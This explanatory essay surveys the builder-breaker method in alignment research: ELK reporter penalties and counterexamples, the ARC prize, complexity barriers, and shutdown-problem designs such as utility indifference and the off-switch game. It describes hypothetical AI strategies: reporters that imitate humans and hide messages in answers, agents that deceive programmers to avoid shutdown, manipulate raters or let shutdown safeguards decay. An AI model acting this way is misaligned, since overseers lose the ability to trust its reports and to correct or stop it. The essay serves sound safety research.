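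When someone asks for the probability that an object is at a particular place and time, the direct translator looks up the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object, then adds the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there at that time. The human simulator takes the counts from each history, works out what a person would infer from them about the objects present, and bases its answer on that inference.

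As the objects get larger, the translator's complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells, because it has to store every cell of every pattern. The human simulator's complexity grows more slowly, because it only has to store how the objects behave. For large enough objects, the human simulator is therefore simpler. It is also faster if people's observations get coarser as the objects get larger, because the translator has to check every cell in a pattern.

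### Computation time

A human simulator has to reason through people's whole model of the world to answer a single question, while a direct translator can look the answer up. The builder might therefore penalise reporters for the time they take. At first this seems to fail for the same reason as the complexity penalty. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, the translator might have to process a large share of them to answer even a simple question, and that takes time even if it does little with each.

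But the two penalties differ because the human simulator's size is fixed, while its running time depends on how hard the questions are. To match the direct translator's answers on hard cases, the simulator has to search for the best explanation of the footage, and harder cases need a longer search. The predictor has already done a similar search to forecast the video. The direct translator can reuse the result, but the human simulator has to start again with human concepts. As AI systems get larger and handle harder cases, the translator may avoid more work.

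Suppose the direct translator takes *cN* steps for a predictor with *N* nodes, and the human simulator takes an average of *H* steps on the training questions. The breaker needs a world in which *H* stays below *cN* however large *N* becomes. If people's model were simple enough for exact inference, *H* would be constant and such a world would be easy to find. Exact inference is impossible in the real world, which contains problems such as recovering a message from its encrypted form. However, the predictor might well be unable to decrypt the message either, and then the direct translator couldn't read it and would gain no advantage. The penalty works only if the training data include enough questions that the predictor has already solved and that would take very many steps to solve again using people's model. The counterexample is a world where the data contain too few such questions.

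Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones, because they couldn't rule out that a clever set of training questions would give the translator a large enough advantage. They left the matter for further research. In its contest rules, the Alignment Research Center assumed that a person questioning the reporter can't think of questions that would force a human simulator into hard inference, but it likewise allowed that whoever designs the training algorithm might find a trick for generating them.

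### Late-computed variables

The predictor generates the predicted video last, because it must first compute what happens to the diamond. It would therefore be suspicious if a reporter needed the video to locate the diamond. The builder could let the reporter select which of the predictor's intermediate results to read, and penalise it for all the computation needed to produce them. That penalty alone would favour a reporter that reads only the predictor's inputs and recomputes everything else, so the penalty also counts the reporter's own computation.

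In the pseudocode, the predictor produces its description of the situation by drawing random numbers and transforming them, and the reporter gets those random numbers instead of the finished description. To use a variable that comes late in the calculation, the reporter has to recompute everything leading up to it, so its running time includes all of that computation.

When a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and the screen rips an hour later, this penalty works as intended. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator has to wait until the end of the video in case a clue like the rip would change a person's mind.

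In the counterexample, a very competent robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera has been tampered with, the predictor is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it doesn't yet know whether the diamond will be stolen. An honest reporter has to wait for the outcome, while a bad reporter can stop as soon as it finds a good argument that either the diamond will be there or people will think it is. If this shortcut saves any time in training, the penalty favors it, and the reporter will then say that the diamond is safe even when it has been stolen and people can't tell.

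Christiano and colleagues treated this as a real counterexample, but the bad reporter differs from a plain human simulator. When it can't use the shortcut, it still has to determine what happens to the diamond, so it probably contains a direct translator along with a trick for avoiding it. They thought it might be possible to extract that translator.

### Working with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, it might compare that predictor's 38th node with its 187th, and its answers would be gibberish if another predictor used those nodes for something else. A human simulator only needs to find the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. The builder could therefore add a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter gives plausible answers.

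A human simulator can get around this penalty if it also contains a description of the predictor it expects. Before each answer, it checks a few randomly chosen details of the predictor and answers with nonsense if any don't match the description. It then works with only one predictor, and the checks take very little time. Its only disadvantage is the added complexity of storing the description, so the builder has to penalize complexity as well.

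Nobody can count all possible predictors, so the algorithm estimates the number by seeing how simple a predictor can be while remaining consistent with the reporter. Write *C* for complexity, *p* for the actual predictor, *p*′ for the simplest consistent one that gradient descent can find, and *r* for the reporter. Leaving out the terms that measure consistency, the penalty is

*C*(*p*) − *C*(*p*′) + *C*(*r*).

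Christiano and colleagues justify this by noting that a dictionary contains a lot of information about the language it translates. If a reporter's parameters also help describe the predictor, the predictor and translator together might take fewer bits to describe than the predictor and human simulator.

Suppose a predictor has 200,000 nodes. With the illustrative figures from before, the translator takes 2,000,000 bits and the human simulator takes 1,000,000. Suppose also that each bit of the translator shortens the predictor's description by one bit, until the description can't be shortened any further.

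| Reporter | Penalty if the predictor takes 3,000,000 bits | Penalty if the predictor takes 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 3,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Human simulator | 4,000,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Human simulator with a stored copy of the predictor | 4,000,000 | 1,010,000 |

The translator wins in the first case, although it is twice as large as the human simulator. The human simulator wins in the second because there is hardly anything to save. A predictor can have a huge number of nodes and still be simple to describe if it uses the same rule everywhere, as a simulation of atoms might. Describing the Game of Life predictor takes little more than the rules for a single cell.

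A builder could object that a realistic predictor can't be this simple. Besides the laws of physics, it needs a description of the world's initial state, including the possibility that the room contains people, and therefore whatever information it has about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the method work. The human simulator describes people as well as the translator does and takes fewer bits, so the translator would have to offset its extra bits by describing the rest of the world more compactly. But they say the question isn't completely settled, and they think the penalty has significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which seems to be typical.

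### Inconsistency across inputs

The last penalty compares a reporter's answers about many different situations. A human simulator's answers may each look reasonable but together can reveal that it is simulating a human. The most obvious sign would be that it reports tampering in one episode but not in a nearly identical one where a person couldn't see the tampering.

Christiano and colleagues also give a subtler example. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. In one set of episodes, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. In some of these episodes, the vault's computer repeatedly reads one location in its memory, which looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor then puts the chance of tampering at 49%, while people, who notice the reads but not their significance,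 still put it at 1%.

The predictor therefore forecasts that the diamond will look safe in about half of these episodes, and the human simulator uses this forecast and the predicted video to simulate how a person would reason. If the diamond looks safe, either the vault stopped the robber or it tampered with the camera. A person would consider these equally likely and would hardly ever have a reason to suppose that both happened.

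| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | about 6% |

The algorithm runs the predictor on many inputs, tabulates how often the reporter gives each combination of answers, and adds a penalty based on how implausible a person would find those frequencies. In the human simulator's answers, tampering and safety almost never occur together, though nothing in the world prevents this. The two might not be independent, for instance if the vault had the resources for only one of them, but the human simulator would still make them seem more opposed than they are.

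This makes dishonesty harder because the reporter has to fit its answers to other situations without knowing which ones the check will include. Christiano and colleagues compare it to a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions much more powerful provers. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Two provers who can't communicate have to give consistent answers without knowing what the verifier has asked the other, and in general they can't work out how to do this even in exponential time. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for a much wider range of problems when there are two provers.

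The breaker replies with a reporter that makes its answers look consistent. It starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that would expose it, and adjusts the answers to cancel them without changing what the camera shows. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some strategy like this always exists, since otherwise the checks would be enough to establish the truth. The adjusted answers could even look more consistent than honest ones, because people have some false beliefs about the world and an honest reporter's answers will sometimes conflict with those beliefs.

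Such a reporter also has to be fast. Adjusting a correlation in the right direction requires information about where people's probabilities are wrong, and the obvious way to get it is to run the enormous predictor many times. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reporter could use an intermediate model instead. If people's model has size *N* and the predictor has size 10¹² × *N*, a model of size 2*N* might reveal many of people's errors with negligible computation. It is far from obvious that a model twice the size of people's would find most of the errors that one a trillion times the size reveals, but it might find the largest ones, which are the most likely to produce a suspicious pattern.

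Christiano and colleagues called their argument against consistency checks very far from watertight and thought it quite possible that some check would give direct translation a large advantage in computation.

### Combining the penalties

Each of these counterexamples depends on a particular fact about the predictor or about people, so a combination of penalties might fail only in a world where several of those facts are true at once. The Alignment Research Center listed nine such facts for its contest, including that the predictor is arbitrarily large but has a short description, and that the human simulator can do its inference with little compute. Entrants had to propose a method that would work in a world where all nine were true, or argue that some were impossible or couldn't occur together. A few of them can occur together, as in the Game of Life example, where the translator is complicated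 and slow but the predictor is simple to describe.

Christiano and colleagues had several ideas for which they knew of no clear counterexample, partly because the ideas were less concrete. One builds on the bad reporter that contains a direct translator along with some tricks. People, with AI help, could look for explicit rules that score as well as possible under the penalties, instead of letting gradient descent find that reporter. Translation would be one of the rules, and developers could keep it and discard the rest. For this to work, the penalties would have to be good enough that typical bad reporters contain a translator, which Christiano and colleagues considered plausible but less than 50% likely.

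Another idea deals with predictors that are simple to describe. The reporter would store only a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle, and then search the predictor for something that fits. This could take far fewer bits than storing the whole translation. But the facts would have to rule out the human simulator, which also fits what people believe about diamonds, and it isn't clear that any simple description can.

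The idea that most excited the researchers was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers are consistent because of the predictor's structure, while a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for stories that people would find coherent. If training could distinguish these reasons, it could penalise the second, but nobody had defined a "reason" precisely enough to try it.

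Christiano and colleagues at first thought the main problem was to find any penalty that prefers the direct translator. After these rounds, several of their methods seemed able to handle the simplest version of the counterexample. They were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones, and if there was, they thought nobody had found a counterexample that captured it cleanly. All five penalties have counterexamples, but those to the speed and consistency penalties are much less certain than the one to the complexity penalty.

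If Christiano and colleagues were given a powerful AI at short notice, they would still use the penalties despite their counterexamples. They would train many reporters with different data and different mixtures of penalties, and reject any plan for which even one reported tampering. Only one reporter would have to notice a given problem, and when reporters disagree, the one with the alarming answer that a person wouldn't have given is more likely to be honest. This stops being true if developers reward reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another. They thought it plausible that this approach would work for ontology mismatch, but expected it to fail for large models that do their own learning or planning.

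## Counterexamples that rule out whole families

The counterexample to the complexity penalty needs only a predictor so large that a translation of its concepts takes longer to describe than a simulation of a person. It defeats nearly every version of the penalty because it works however complexity is measured. Proposals form a family when they share the feature that a single counterexample exploits. To rescue any of them, the builder has to remove that feature or show that the breaker's world is implausible.

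Attacking the whole family first saves a lot of work. If a builder's loose idea leaves ten yes-or-no details undecided, it has 1,024 versions, and an argument that uses none of those details rules them all out. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski also counts a fiddly technical objection as a good sign for the plan, because a breaker with a broader objection should have used it. Demski also recommends keeping a growing list of types of counterexample.

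A breaker risks describing the family too broadly and including proposals that the counterexample doesn't apply to. This problem came up in the largest attempt so far to sort alignment proposals by how they fail.

### The ELK prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ways to train an honest reporter. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that it evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000. By the end it had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

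The organisers gave a method a prize if they thought it got past every counterexample they had listed so far, which didn't mean that it worked. They sorted about 90% of the entries into families by the counterexample that defeated them. They had already considered most of the approaches, and hadn't expected entrants' ideas to be so similar. They admitted that they made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

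Entrants couldn't always see why a counterexample applied to their proposals. One submitted some rough ideas, including a way to force the AI's concepts to be compatible with people's, and learned that the Alignment Research Center thought its existing counterexamples broadly covered the ideas. The entrant then posted them publicly to ask why.

### Rewarding informative answers

The human simulator's answers depend only on the video, while the direct translator's answers also depend on what happened. Several entrants proposed using this difference by rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

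The breaker responds with a reporter that gives random but plausible answers. If a person watching the video would see a 10% chance that the camera was hacked, the reporter reports a hack in 10% of such episodes, using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose which ones. Its answers vary with the state but are unrelated to what happened. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this reporter is also much simpler and faster than one that translates. The Alignment Research Center had already listed that assumption, so the best proposals of this kind got honourable mentions.

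A builder could reward useful variation instead. The most common version trains a second AI to guess the predictor's internal activations from the reporter's answers, and rewards the reporter when the guesses are good. Random answers may do badly at this because, although they might contain enough information to work out the seed, a second AI with limited computing power might never work it out.

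However, the reporter can hide messages in its answers. If it can phrase each answer in two ways, it can hide a thousand bits in a thousand answers without changing what they mean. It can also use "yes" and "no" as a code when answering questions that people can't answer. The organisers believed that such channels are essentially always available, so this counterexample needed no substantive new assumption. The proposals it defeated again got only honourable mentions.

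Other entrants tried to close the channels by removing variation in wording or allowing only a few possible answers, and by requiring the answers to be consistent so that the reporter couldn't invent each one separately. The reporter then has to encode any message in its choice of an entire possible world that fits what people can see. There may be no fast way to do this, so the breaker has to assume that there is one. Encoding a message would be easy if the questions covered something unconnected to everything else, such as events on the dark side of the moon. The builder can drop questions like that, but any case of possible tampering leaves many relevant facts open, including whether there was any tampering. The organisers considered the existence of a fast method a substantive extra pessimistic assumption and awarded prizes to proposals that forced them to make it.

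### Looking for a model of people inside the reporter

A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, and some entrants proposed looking for that model. Developers could train another model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations, or measure how much they have to alter the reporter before it predicts people well. If the reporter is very useful for predicting people, it is probably a human simulator.

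The breaker responds with a scrambled human simulator, which gives the same answers as the original but is no help with any other task, because unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. The extreme version uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that if two programs have equal size and identical behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. The Alignment Research Center thought weaker scrambling would be enough to defeat each concrete proposal.

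Scrambling makes the reporter larger and slower, but it may still be less complex than the direct translator. In the earlier illustration with a million-node predictor, the direct translator took 10,000,000 bits and the human simulator 1,000,000, so scrambling could add almost 9,000,000 bits before the complexity penalty favoured the translator. This counterexample relies on the familiar assumption that the human simulator is small, and it also assumes that a suitable form of scrambling exists.

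The same counterexample defeats a proposal that looks different. Christiano and colleagues had penalised reporters that work with many predictors, and the bad reporter avoided the penalty by checking for the right predictor and answering with nonsense if it found a different one. Two entrants suggested also penalising any reporter that someone could easily *convert* into one that works with many predictors. But a scrambled reporter avoids this penalty too, because nobody can easily convert it into anything. Both proposals depend on how hard it is to adapt the reporter, so they belong to the same family.

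### Continuity and compression

In a hypothetical series of robberies, a thief puts up a screen showing a fake picture of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up in the first robbery and half as long in each one after that. In the tenth it takes about two thousandths of a second, and for the first time it fits between two camera frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth robberies. The human simulator reports that the diamond is missing in the first nine and safe in the tenth. A penalty on reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed should therefore favour the direct translator.

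Applying the penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is how much the predictor's activations have changed. In the breaker's world, the predictor stores what it knows as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes the list very little but can completely change what it describes, so the honest reporter's answers jump too. The builder could require the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, but the world itself may not be smooth. A tiny difference in a ball's momentum can determine whether it gets over a hill or rolls back, and so where it is a few seconds later. The contest's organisers knew of no definition of continuity that avoids these problems.

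Another group of entrants wanted to compress the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter. The compressed state would have to contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, but too little to reconstruct the video. Without the video, the reporter would have difficulty working out what a person would believe.

In the counterexample, the compressor simulates the human itself. It computes the probability a person would assign to every combination of answers to the questions, then uses the shortest possible code to pick out one combination. This leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people, so it is more compact than any compression that would help an honest reporter. But it may take far too much computation. Forty yes-or-no questions have about a trillion combinations of answers, and the simplest method has to consider every possible world.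 The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure that a feasible version exists, and thought that compression does make things harder for a bad reporter. Some settings allow approximations that need little computation, but assuming that one is available is a further pessimistic assumption. The organisers expected that in practice the best compressor would translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

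The contest produced several other families.

| Proposal | The breaker's reply |
|---|---|
| Let the reporter read only a few of the predictor's activations | It may take fewer activations to tell what a person will believe than to tell what is true |
| Alter the predictor's state just enough to change one answer, rerun it, and check that the other answers make sense | The reporter reads the alteration as a coded message and describes what a person would say if the message were true |
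| Train reporters for gradually more capable predictors, and penalise only the change at each step | The predictor adopts a second way of predicting, and a human simulator for it is cheaper than a second translator |
| Let the predictor hand over work to an AI that reasons in human terms, so that it gains by describing the situation honestly | The reporter describes an imaginary world containing a computer that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs |

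The second proposal in the table was Demski's own. The reply to the third also requires assuming that a predictor with two ways of predicting gains less from learning to translate between them than from improving the new one.

Most of these replies assume a world where simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating. A builder who showed this to be impossible would bring much of the list back into consideration.

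### Feedback that also fits a model of the feedback

Demski places the human simulator in a much larger class. The feedback developers use to teach an AI may fit what they mean to teach, but it also fits an exact model of the process that produces the feedback. An AI that has learned this model and aims for good feedback will plausibly try to manipulate the feedback, for example by wireheading or by deceiving the people who rate it.

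A cleverer kind of feedback might escape this argument. One candidate is to let people rate hypothetical situations, an idea from a paper by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward channels. Demski credits that paper with significant headway in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. Let *g*(*s*) be the value people intend a situation *s* to have, and *c*(*s*) the number the reward circuit would output there. Ordinary feedback can't contradict the hypothesis that *c* is the goal. But people can give a low rating to a hypothetical situation *z* in which the AI has rewired the circuit to output the highest possible number, and that rating contradicts *c* and agrees with *g*.

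The breaker can now replace *c* with *h*(*s*), the rating people outside the situation give when asked about *s*. Since *h*(*z*) is low, the new goal fits the new data. An AI pursuing *h* has no reason to rewire its circuit, but it might try to manipulate the raters, wherever they are. If people also give a low rating to a situation in which the AI manipulates raters, that rating is another value of *h*, and an accurate model of the rating process fits any rating the process produces. Feedback on hypothetical situations therefore rules out one dangerous goal but leaves the rest of the class.

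The argument applies to every scheme in which feedback is the only evidence about the goal. Demski sees two possible ways around it. Training could be based on the network's internals as well as its outputs, which might in principle remove the ambiguity altogether, though Demski doesn't fully expect it to. Or training could start with a reliable preference for honest hypotheses over deceptive ones that fit the same data.

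Turner suggested that the outcome may be tolerable even if training strengthens both goals, because an agent can value several things. Demski replied that this depends on how the agent combines them. Suppose one goal assigns a value of 1 to outcome A and 2 to outcome B, and the other assigns 2 to A and 1 to B. An agent that puts 51% of the weight on the first goal and maximises expected value gets 1.49 from A and 1.51 from B, so it always chooses B. If the second goal is the intended one, this slight majority for the first is enough to override it completely. An agent that bargains between its goals would instead flip a coin, for an average value of 1.5 under each goal. Demski doubted that deep reinforcement learning would produce a bargaining agent by default.

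### Barriers in complexity theory

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, have proved that whole families of arguments fail. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) describes a barrier result as one showing that a certain technique is not enough to prove a certain theorem. The most famous barriers concern whether P equals NP. Roughly, P contains the problems that computers can solve quickly, and NP contains the problems whose solutions computers can check quickly. Lance Fortnow's example, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. It is easy to check the 44,850 pairs in a proposed group, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying them all. Most theorists believe that P and NP are different,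 but to prove it they have to show that every efficient algorithm fails on a problem like this one.

The first barrier is relativization. An oracle is a black box that answers questions of some kind in a single step. Many proofs about programs remain valid when every program is given the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. But theorists have constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. If a proof that P and NP are different remained valid with every oracle, it would apply to the first one, where its conclusion is false. The second oracle rules out proofs that they are equal in the same way, so no proof of this kind can settle the question.

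The natural-proofs barrier applies to a common way of proving that a function needs a large circuit. The prover finds a property that most functions have, that a computer can test efficiently from a table of the function's values, and that no function with a small circuit has. Such a test would distinguish random functions from the imitation random ones used in cryptography, which have small circuits. If that kind of cryptography is secure, no such test exists, so no proof of this kind can work.

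Theorists had meanwhile found proofs that don't relativize, by replacing logical formulas with polynomials, which can be evaluated at many points besides 0 and 1. The third barrier, algebrization, extends the first one to these proofs by letting programs also consult a polynomial version of the oracle. The proofs remain valid with these extended oracles, but some of the oracles make P and NP equal and others make them different, so these techniques can't settle the question either.

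All three barriers work like a breaker's attack on a family. For relativization, the shared feature is that the argument holds whichever oracle is present, and the counterexample is an oracle that makes P and NP equal. The feature and the counterexample are both exactly defined, so unlike in the ELK contest, nobody has to judge whether a story is plausible. The natural-proofs barrier depends on an unproved assumption about cryptography, much as the harder breaks in the contest depended on extra assumptions about the world.

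Barriers should help researchers by telling them where not to look. A recent test is an algebraic cousin of the P versus NP question, known as VP versus VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both settled with proofs released on 23 November 2026. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables both have an enormous number of terms. The determinant has a shortcut, and the new proofs show that the permanent has none using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof gives a minimum size for an *n* × *n* table of

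2^(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))),

where Ω means "at least some constant times". A polynomial *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*) with logarithms to base 2, and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually exceeds *k* log *n* for any fixed *k*.

Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says the barriers guided these proofs. Both proofs end with diagonalization, an old technique that constructs something to differ from every item on a list. Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, thinks diagonalization should let them avoid the natural-proofs barrier, because it targets a specially built object and doesn't need a property that most functions share. He expected that the proofs also get around an algebraic version of relativization but couldn't yet explain how. Aaronson's explanation about natural proofs came after the fact, and knowledge of the barriers may still have helped.

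The case also shows how easily people can read too much into a barrier. A proof escapes a barrier if even one of its steps lacks the shared feature. Proofs that use diagonalization alone typically relativize, so a researcher might have concluded from the first barrier that diagonalization was a dead end, but the proofs in this case combine it with other methods. They don't use Geometric Complexity Theory, a long-running programme that had aimed at the same result through algebraic geometry.

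P versus NP is still open. Computational Complexity explains that the new result doesn't imply even the corresponding statement about ordinary circuits, which may be much more powerful than algebraic ones. In December 2026, Fortnow saw no good approach to P versus NP and didn't expect a proof in his lifetime. A commenter there objected that people might once have said the same about the best way to pack spheres, because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement, but mathematicians eventually found a proof.

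### Impossibility theorems and how designers escape them

Unlike a barrier, which rules out only a way of proving something, an impossibility theorem rules out the thing itself under stated assumptions. Friedl and colleagues prove two impossibility theorems that cover part of Demski's class. Both are about evaluation simulators, which give whatever answer the evaluator would approve.

The first theorem applies when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training and the AI performs optimally. A designer can avoid it by training only on questions the evaluator gets right. The designer can also give up optimal performance, for example by adding a penalty larger than what the AI gains from copying mistakes.

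By the second theorem, training that is indifferent between equally capable agents *may* still produce an evaluation simulator even after the designer removes all the mistakes. The designer can avoid this by making training favor some of these agents over others, which is the purpose of the five regularizers, or by using information from inside the network. Dropping an assumption doesn't always help, though. If the AI and its developers divide the world into different variables, neither theorem applies, but honest answers are probably even harder to get.

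In a passage quoted in Aphyr's *Impossibility proofs*, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch observes that developers often keep trying to build systems that a theorem has proved impossible, and that they aren't necessarily being obstinate. They may be able to settle for a system that works with a high enough probability, and because of the theorem, they then have to clarify what they are claiming. An alignment researcher who replaces the worst-case standard with a probabilistic one is doing the same thing.

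In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch recommends alternating between looking for a solution and trying to prove that none exists, switching whenever you get stuck. Working only on the impossibility proof is a bad idea because the task might turn out to be possible. The builder-breaker game also alternates, but its breaker usually attacks one proposal or family of proposals, whereas Lynch tries to prove that no solution exists.

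An interview in Communications of the ACM describes how this worked for the problem of getting databases on separate computers to agree on whether to complete a transaction, when some computers may stop and messages can take arbitrarily long. The researchers first hoped to find an algorithm, since they already had one for approximate agreement. When their attempts failed, they looked for an impossibility proof, and after going back and forth they closed in on the answer fairly quickly. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee agreement if even one computer may stop.

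## Proposals for AI that accepts shutdown and the objections to them

For more than ten years, researchers have also alternated between proposing designs for an AI that lets people switch it off and proving theorems about the problem. This is harder than it sounds, because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, even without a survival instinct. It will usually achieve less of that goal once it is off.

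The standard statement of the problem comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone, and the shutdown problem is a small, formal piece of this. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts once more. The programmers have two utility functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes. The normal one is a first and possibly flawed attempt at stating their goals, and the other rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function that meets five requirements:

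1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises the normal utility function.

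Soares and colleagues considered two obvious ideas unpromising. One is to penalise deception and manipulation. The agent would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways to do it that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. The other is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but doesn't know what produces it, would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

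### Paying the agent to shut down

The simplest combination gives the agent a fixed amount of utility for shutting down. Suppose the agent expects 100 if nobody presses the button, gets 50 for shutting down, and assigns a 50% chance to a press, so its expected utility is 75. Suppose it can also deceive the programmers into never pressing the button, and doing so lowers its utility by 1. It then expects 99 from deceiving them, so it does. If shutting down gives 150 instead, the agent wants someone to press the button. If it can't reach the button itself, it might do something harmful on purpose so that the programmers press it.

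A payment of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. If it wins a lottery and now expects 200, it has a reason to prevent shutdown again. Utility indifference, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, therefore adjusts the payment to the agent's expectations. For an action *a*, let *N*(*a*) be the normal utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and *S*(*a*) the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does. After a press, the agent gets its shutdown utility plus a correction:

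*C*(*a*) = *N*(*a*) − *S*(*a*).

With the correction added, the agent's expected utility after a press is *S*(*a*) + *C*(*a*) = *N*(*a*), the same as without one. If it expects 100 without a press and 10 with one before the correction, the correction is 90 and it expects 100 either way. Blocking the button gains it nothing. If blocking lowers its utility by 1, the agent expects 99 if it blocks the button and 100 if it doesn't, so it leaves the button alone.

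However, the agent also has no reason to keep its shutdown system working. Suppose upkeep lowers the agent's utility by 1, and without upkeep the machines it controls will not respond to the button, which reduces its shutdown utility from 10 to 0.

| Choice | Normal utility if nobody presses | Shutdown utility if somebody presses | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the system | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
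| Let it decay | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The agent lets the system decay. A shutdown function that penalizes decay more heavily doesn't help, because if decay scored −1,000,000, the correction would rise to 1,000,100 and the total would still be 100. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't accept any loss of normal utility, however small, to preserve its ability to shut down. In their example, an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site wouldn't make even a small effort to ensure that the machines stop when someone presses the button.

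This failure violates only the fourth requirement, since the agent itself still shuts down when it observes the button being pressed. But the failure would be hard to fix, because the correction that makes the agent indifferent also compensates it for the damage. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, according to Soares and colleagues, but the agent then acts as though it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

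The claim that the agent gains nothing by blocking the button also has an exception. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches the toss. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so *N*(*a*) is 10. The correction guarantees the same amount after a press, so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm. Now suppose an arm already exists that presses the button after heads. The button stays unpressed only after tails, so *N*(*a*) is 0, and the agent can raise it to 5 by removing the arm, which blocks the press.

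The agent therefore gains nothing from blocking only if a press gives no information about how well things are going. If programmers tend to press the button just when the agent gets something it values highly, the agent has a reason to change that tendency. This violates the second requirement, and building the arm violates the third. Soares and colleagues thought it might fix both problems to calculate the expectation from what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of from what an unpressed button implies about the coin.

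They were less hopeful about the upkeep problem, because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. Preserving the ability to shut down takes effort away from the normal goal, and nobody had said how much effort the agent should devote to it. Giving shutdown absolute priority would not solve this, since the agent might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. It is also hard to define shutdown for an agent halfway through constructing a building, because stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby.

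*A pedagogical guide to corrigibility*, which explains the 2015 paper, emphasises that the paper's results follow directly from maximising expected utility and don't depend on any unusual assumption about agents. Later work kept returning to the fourth requirement, that the AI should want to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself. Arbital's *Utility indifference* includes this requirement in its definition of the goal. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), which develops the approach further, identifies it as the requirement that the 2015 designs provably fail.

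### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues concluded from this work that such an agent can at best be indifferent to its off switch. They wanted to give it a positive reason to keep the switch. In their view, the earlier agents treated a person pressing the button like a lightning strike, an event that ends their work and gives them no information. If the agent aims to satisfy a person's preferences and isn't sure what they are, a press is evidence that it was about to do something the person didn't want.

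In the game, a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Let *U* be the action's value to the human, which the robot doesn't know, and let switching off be worth 0. If the human allows the action exactly when *U* isn't negative, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

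Δ = min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0)}.

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, illustrates the result with a robot, Rob, that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it outright has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, with an average value of 30, and a 40% chance that she refuses, with a value of 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 18, so Δ is 8.

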